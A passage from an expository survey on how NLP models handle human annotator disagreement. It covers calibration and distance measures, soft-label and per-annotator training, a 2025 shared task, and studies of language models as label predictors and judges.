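Total variation avoids both problems but can be misleading when panels are small. Suppose that 90% of the population would choose neutral and 10% entailment, and that a panel of five people labels each item. About 59% of panels will be unanimous for neutral. The average distance from the panels' votes will be 0.100 for a model that predicts 100% neutral and 0.118 for a model that predicts the true 90–10 split. Total variation therefore gives the better score to the model that leaves out the minority label. Cross-entropy is lowest on average for a model that predicts the true shares, however few votes there are, so it is the safer choice for datasets with only a few labels per item.

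### Calibration when people disagree

A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which they forecast a 70% chance of rain. To test classifiers in a similar way, researchers group items by the probability the model gives its top label, then compare the average probability in each group with the share of top labels that match the gold label. The average gap, weighted by group size, is the expected calibration error.

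Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, showed that this test penalises a model for correctly predicting how human judgments are distributed. If an item splits 60–40, a model that predicts the human distribution exactly gives the majority label a probability of 0.6. Its top label always matches the majority's, so on a hundred such items its accuracy is 100%, its confidence is 60%, and its calibration error is 0.4. On the SNLI items in ChaosNLI, this perfect model has an error of 0.25, while RoBERTa, trained in the usual way, has an error of 0.14 and so appears better calibrated.

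The ordinary test is still useful because it measures how far to trust that the model's answer is the majority's. A model that knows people split 60–40 on an item should be certain which answer the majority gives, so its confidence in that answer can't also represent the share of people who would give it.

Baan and colleagues therefore compare the model's probabilities with the human votes on each item. They propose three measures:

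- the difference in entropy, which shows whether the model spreads its probabilities as widely as people spread their votes
- whether the model puts the labels in the same order of popularity as people do
- the total variation distance

A model can match the entropy of the human labels and still predict the wrong distribution, so entropy alone is not enough to score it. A model that split the parachute pair evenly between neutral and contradiction would have exactly the right entropy, but its total variation distance from the human distribution would be 0.5.

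The new measures lead to a different assessment of temperature scaling, a popular way to reduce overconfidence. This method divides a model's raw scores by a constant, called the temperature, before converting them into probabilities. With a temperature of 2, the value Baan and colleagues used, Model A's probabilities for the parachute pair become 0.69, 0.21 and 0.10, and its distance from the human votes falls from 0.42 to 0.29. But the same constant applies to every item, so if a model correctly gives 0.98 to a label that everyone chose, temperature scaling cuts this to 0.83.

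For RoBERTa, temperature scaling lowered the expected calibration error from 0.14 to 0.03, but it lowered the average total variation distance only from 0.26 to 0.22. It produced fewer very bad predictions but also fewer near-perfect ones. Baan and colleagues chose the temperature using the test items themselves, which favoured the method.

### Early results

A model trained on gold labels might still learn where people disagree, for instance by giving less extreme probabilities to unclear items. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested this with BERT, a language model from 2018. They trained a separate copy on each of their five datasets, converted the ratings they had collected to labels, and compared these with BERT's probabilities. They used only the 289 pairs on which the original label, the majority label from the new ratings and BERT's top label agreed, so a mismatch could not be explained by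 BERT choosing the wrong label.

The average cross-entropy was 0.37. If people's answers had followed BERT's probabilities, chance variation would have produced about 0.03. BERT sometimes gave one label nearly all the probability when people disagreed, and sometimes spread it across labels when they agreed. The spread depended more on the dataset than on the item. BERT usually gave one label a high probability on SNLI and nearly always spread its probabilities on the news sentences.

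Nie and colleagues tested nine models, including versions of BERT and RoBERTa, on ChaosNLI. When they grouped the items by entropy, accuracy fell from about 0.9 on the items with the most agreement to about 0.5 on those with the least. The table gives the average Jensen-Shannon distance from the human distribution, where a lower value means a closer match.

| | SNLI items | MNLI items |
|---|---|---|
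| Equal probability for every label | 0.383 | 0.302 |
| Best model | 0.220 | 0.306 |
| RoBERTa, large version | 0.221 | 0.311 |
| A second panel of 100 people | 0.061 | 0.070 |

On the MNLI items, no model did better than giving every label a probability of one third, partly because Nie and colleagues had selected contested items, for which a uniform guess is often not far off. But the second panel came much closer, so there was plenty for a model to learn.

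The large version of RoBERTa was more accurate than the smaller one on MNLI (64% compared with 59%), but its predictions were slightly further from the distribution of human judgments. This is unsurprising, since both models were trained only to predict gold labels.

### Training on distributions

The most direct solution is to change the training target. When the target is the single label "entailment", the model's penalty on the parachute pair is −ln q(entailment). This is lowest when the model assigns entailment a probability of 1, so training pushes Model B towards Model A's answer. With soft labels, researchers use the human distribution as the target and cross-entropy as the penalty, which for this pair is lowest when the model assigns entailment and neutral a probability of one half each.

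Soft labels don't require a new algorithm. Training on a 50–50 distribution is equivalent to showing the model the pair twice, once with each label, and averaging the penalties. The main obstacle is the cost of collecting votes, although Kohli's results suggest that three per item provide most of the improvement in matching the distribution.

Some researchers train a model directly on the measure used to score it. In the 2025 Learning with Disagreements competition, the PromotionGo team minimised the absolute difference between the predicted and actual shares of votes for each label on an irony task, and tied for first place. Most items in that dataset had about five votes, so this approach risks teaching a model to ignore small minorities.

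### Modelling each annotator

A soft label combines people who may apply the labels differently. Gantt, Kane and White (2020), in *Natural Language Inference with Mixed Effects*, trained models to predict each annotator's answer instead. Their simpler model calculates one set of scores for the sentence pair and adds an offset for each annotator:

P(label k from annotator a) ∝ exp(sₖ + ρₐₖ)

Here sₖ is the shared score for label k, and ρₐₖ is annotator a's offset, or how much they favour that label. Suppose the shared scores for the parachute pair are 1 for entailment, 1 for neutral and −2 for contradiction. An annotator with no offsets has a 49% chance of choosing entailment and the same chance of choosing neutral. A strict annotator with offsets of −0.5 for entailment and +0.5 for neutral has a 26% chance of choosing entailment and a 72% chance of choosing neutral.

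The model treats the offsets, which statisticians call random effects, as draws from a bell curve centred on zero, and estimates the curve's spread from the data. This keeps the model from estimating a large offset for someone based on only a few labels.

The more flexible model has a separate output layer for every annotator. It can learn that one annotator says "neutral" more often than another, and also that the two respond differently to the same feature of a sentence.

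Gantt and colleagues used two datasets with ten annotators per pair. Annotators chose from the three standard labels in one dataset and used a slider in the other. In the table, a score of 0 means a model did no better than giving the same answer to every pair, and 1 is the best possible score for a model that can't tell annotators apart.

| Model | Labels, familiar annotators | Labels, new annotators | Slider, familiar annotators | Slider, new annotators |
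|---|---|---|---|---|
| No annotator information | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Offset for each annotator | 1.15 | 0.98 | 1.53 | 0.20 |
| Separate output layer | 1.17 | 0.42 | 1.42 | 0.05 |

Accounting for the annotator helped a lot, particularly with the slider, which people use in very different ways. Separate output layers had no significant advantage over simple offsets. Gantt and colleagues infer that annotators differ mostly in how they use the response scale rather than in how they interpret the sentences.

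That result may be due to the sentences, which were deliberately empty and left little room for the differences of interpretation in the papyrus or stadium items. A typical premise was "Someone knew that something happened", with the hypothesis "That thing happened." For new annotators, separate output layers did badly on both datasets, and offsets helped only with labels.

### The 2025 competition

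The 2025 competition compared many of these methods on the same data. Fifteen teams submitted predictions for up to four datasets. They could predict the distribution of answers to each item, the answers of particular annotators, or both. The table compares the best team's error with that of a baseline that always predicted the most common distribution or answer in the training data.

| Task | Annotators | Distribution: best team | Distribution: baseline | Individuals: best team | Individuals: baseline |
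|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm, rated 1 to 6 | 872 | 0.746 | 1.170 | 0.156 | 0.239 |
| Irony, yes or no | 506 | 0.422 | 0.518 | 0.289 | 0.316 |
| Paraphrase, rated −5 to 5 | 4 | 0.983 | 3.231 | 0.080 | 0.362 |
| NLI, from VariErr | 4 | 0.233 | 0.595 | 0.124 | 0.345 |

The errors aren't comparable between rows. For irony, the distribution error is twice the total variation distance. For the two rating tasks, the organisers used the Wasserstein distance, which also counts how far along the scale the probability has to move, so predicting a 5 when people gave a 4 adds less error than predicting a 1.

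Teams predicted individual annotators' answers best when only four people had labelled the whole dataset. On the irony task, which had 506 annotators, the best team got about 29% of individual answers wrong, compared with 32% for the baseline. No other team beat the baseline significantly. Every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the competition didn't test predictions for new annotators, where Gantt and colleagues' models struggled.

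The overall winner, Opt-ICL, used a large language model trained first on more than 40 datasets with a lot of disagreement and then on each competition dataset. To predict someone's answer, the team filled the prompt with examples of that person's earlier answers. These examples greatly improved the predictions, while age, gender and other demographic details made almost no difference. Another team found that nationality and ethnicity did help a smaller model.

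The top three teams all predicted individual answers first and then combined them into a distribution. One of them, twinhter, used a small BERT-based model and had the lowest errors on both four-annotator datasets. Good results therefore did not require large language models, at least when a model could learn the habits of a few annotators.

### Learning from explanations

The paraphrase and NLI datasets also included annotators' reasons for their answers, and all three leading teams used them. Explanations can show a person's standards more clearly than labels do. But an explanation such as "the premise doesn't mention it" almost gives away the label, so predicting the label of a test item is much easier with its explanation than from the sentences alone.

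A team called Uncertain Mis(Takes) used a language model to write 128 explanations for each NLI item. A second model grouped explanations that implied one another. The team then used the entropy over these groups, along with the text, to predict the distribution of labels. If the explanations fall into several unrelated groups, the item probably supports more than one interpretation. The team tied for first place on the NLI distribution task with this method, which requires no human explanation of a new item.

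### What reasoning changes

Many newer language models write out a chain of thought before they answer. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested whether this helps seven open models match the distributions of human labels in ChaosNLI. The models included OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a Qwen3 model and two models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. Chen and colleagues calculated each model's probabilities for the answer options before and after it reasoned.

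Reasoning usually brought the models' probabilities closer to the human votes. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two, which is the square of the distance in the ChaosNLI table, fell in 19 of 21 comparisons. Accuracy rose for all seven models on SNLI and abductive inference, but fell for five on MNLI. For example, the Qwen3 model's accuracy on MNLI fell from 69% to 64%, while its divergence improved from 0.093 to 0.080.

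Chen and colleagues then gave each model the other models' chains of thought. Models that read the same text should score alike if the text determines the result, whereas each model's score should stay much the same across texts if the model determines it. The table shows how much of the variation in scores the text and the model each explained.

| | MNLI | SNLI | Abductive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: explained by the text | 99.5% | 98.6% | 99.4% |
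| Divergence: explained by the text | 8.7% | 22.2% | 15.2% |
| Divergence: explained by the model | 83.3% | 67.7% | 76.9% |

The chain of thought almost completely determined the top label, probably because it usually ends by stating an answer. When Chen and colleagues cut off its last tenth on MNLI, the remaining text explained only 65% of the variation in accuracy. How the rest of the probability was divided depended mostly on the model.

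These percentages describe differences among the seven models and their texts, not the total benefit of reasoning. If all seven texts improved every model's match by the same amount, they would explain none of the variation, so the results don't show that reasoning is useless for predicting disagreement. They suggest that a model can adopt another model's conclusion without adopting its uncertainty. Chen and colleagues propose training models to keep track of the competing answers as they reason, instead of rewarding only the final choice.

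### Emotions and photographs

Results are similar for emotion labels. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used 2,000 Reddit comments, each labelled by three to five people choosing among 28 categories. They asked four language models to label each comment 40 times, and treated the share of responses for each emotion as the model's distribution. They also tested a version of RoBERTa already trained on the same collection of comments.

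| Model | Divergence from people | Correlation with people's entropy |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, trained on the collection | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.56 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59 | 0.20 |

The small trained model came much closer to human judgments than the general models did, although any overlap between the 2,000 comments and its training data would inflate its score. Some of the remaining gap is unavoidable because, with so many categories and so few annotators, two human panels would often give quite different distributions.

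The language models also did worse than RoBERTa on comments where all the annotators agreed, with divergences between 0.31 and 0.56, compared with 0.10 for RoBERTa. A failure to represent disagreement can't explain this, because the annotators didn't disagree on these comments. Much of the problem seems to be that the language models apply the emotion categories differently from the annotators. For example, GPT-5.4-mini, Llama and Claude all chose "disapproval" too often.

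To reduce the gap, Inoshita and colleagues learned a correction for each emotion from some of the comments and applied it to the rest. This lowered the divergence by 12% to 14% for three of the models but made Qwen's match slightly worse.

Riedler and colleagues asked people to judge SNLI items twice, once with the caption and once with the photograph. They then tested 13 models that accept text and pictures on the same items. The models had between 2 and 27 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

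| | Caption | Photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Best accuracy | 91.4% | 61.8% |
| Lowest average total variation distance | 0.185 | 0.388 |
| Typical correlation with people's entropy | 0.24 | 0.15 |

The caption scores overstate how well the models did. Riedler and colleagues had chosen items whose gold label was neutral, and most of their own annotators' majority labels were neutral too, so a model that always answered "neutral" could have been up to 86% accurate. With photographs, the models identified most of the entailments but only 4% to 42% of the contradictions, depending on the model.

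Based on the published vote patterns, a model that always gave the majority label a probability of 1 would have an average total variation distance of 0.16 for captions and 0.18 for photographs, lower than any of the 13 models achieved. A model could therefore score very well on this dataset without predicting disagreement, and the large distances for photographs come mostly from choosing the wrong label. Scoring contested items separately, or checking the correlation with entropy, is a better way to measure whether a model recognises disagreement.

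The models in these three studies were mostly small or openly available. Larger models may match people's votes on contested items more closely, but higher accuracy alone wouldn't show this, since a model can choose the right label more often without matching those votes any better.

### Model judges and human panels

Researchers increasingly use language models as judges, to label data or rate other models' answers. If one model can't reproduce the distribution of human labels, adding different models may not help much. Li and colleagues found that their panel of 32 models was worth only two to four human labels per item on ChaosNLI.

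They arrived at this number by comparing squared errors. If h is the human distribution for an item, the average squared error of a single random human label is 1 − Σhᵢ², and the error of m labels is m times smaller. Averaged over the MNLI items, one human label has an error of about 0.454. The models' combined votes had an error of 0.197, so the panel was worth:

0.454 / 0.197 = 2.3 human labels

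On 1,000 online comments labelled as toxic or not, a different panel of 32 models was worth only 1.5 human labels.

A better choice of models helps more than a larger panel. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two of them. In all eight tests, some replacement improved both the accuracy of the majority vote and the match to the human distribution. The replacement models ranked 15th or lower in individual accuracy, but they made different mistakes from the models that stayed. These gains are somewhat overstated because Li and colleagues chose and scored the panels on the same items.

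Each model in the study gave one label per item, with randomness set to its minimum. A label therefore counted the same whether the model gave it a probability of 60% or 100%. Panels that combined the models' probabilities might match people's judgments better.

How closely a language model's ratings match human ratings also depends on which people did the rating. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, had a language model rate 1,600 summaries of news articles that two human panels had already rated. The model's ratings had an average correlation of 0.55 with those of three experts, but only 0.04 with those of five online annotators. Increasing the model's size from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters raised its correlation with the experts from 0.13 to 0.55, but its correlation with the online annotators stayed close to zero.

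Each online annotator's ratings had a correlation of about 0.62 with the average of the others, so they weren't answering at random. But the experts' ratings predicted the online ratings no better than the model's did. The online ratings varied with the article and hardly at all with the program that wrote the summary, so the two panels seem to have judged different things. A distribution that pooled all eight people would describe neither panel, and a model that matched it would be hard to interpret.

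### Learning people's mistakes

A model that matches human labels perfectly also reproduces human mistakes. On the item about diners in a packed restaurant, 23 of 100 annotators chose entailment, although nothing in the premise suggests that anyone stole the seats. A model that gives entailment a probability of 0.23 gets a perfect score, and a model that correctly rejects entailment scores lower.

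Whether a model should reproduce human misreadings depends on what the model is for. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski want models to make the inferences that people make. A writer who wants to know how readers will misunderstand a sentence needs a model that predicts misreadings, but a program that checks whether a summary is faithful to its source should not make the same mistakes as readers.

For the second purpose, researchers can remove the errors before they calculate the distribution. Without the entailment votes, the restaurant item becomes 74% neutral and 26% contradiction. The model that copied the original votes is now 0.23 from the target. Deleting unpopular labels would be a poor way to remove errors, because most of the rarest labels in VariErr had an annotator who still defended them on review.

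Human review is slow, so researchers have tried to automate it. *VariErr NLI* reports that GPT-4 was the best automatic method it tested for finding errors, but performed worse than people. *EVADE* (2025) uses language models for both rounds of VariErr's procedure. The models write explanations for the possible labels, then judge whether each explanation is valid. Removing the errors the models found improved later training more than removing the errors people found.

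This is evidence that cleaning the labels can change results, and that people don't have to do all the cleaning. It is weaker evidence that the deleted labels were mistakes, because training can also become easier when a filter removes valid but unusual answers. A language model that favours common interpretations might remove such answers. A better test would be for people who had not seen the model's outputs to review a sample of the deleted labels.

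Even a perfect filter would leave the remaining labels weighted by how many annotators chose them. In Palomaki and colleagues' riboflavin example, "prevents" would remain as an acceptable answer, but its one vote would give it less weight than "associated with", which had four. A model that gave the two answers equal probability would lose marks, although nothing in the sentence makes either one more correct. Researchers who care only about whether an answer is acceptable could instead give full marks for any acceptable label, but someone would first have to judge which labels are acceptable.
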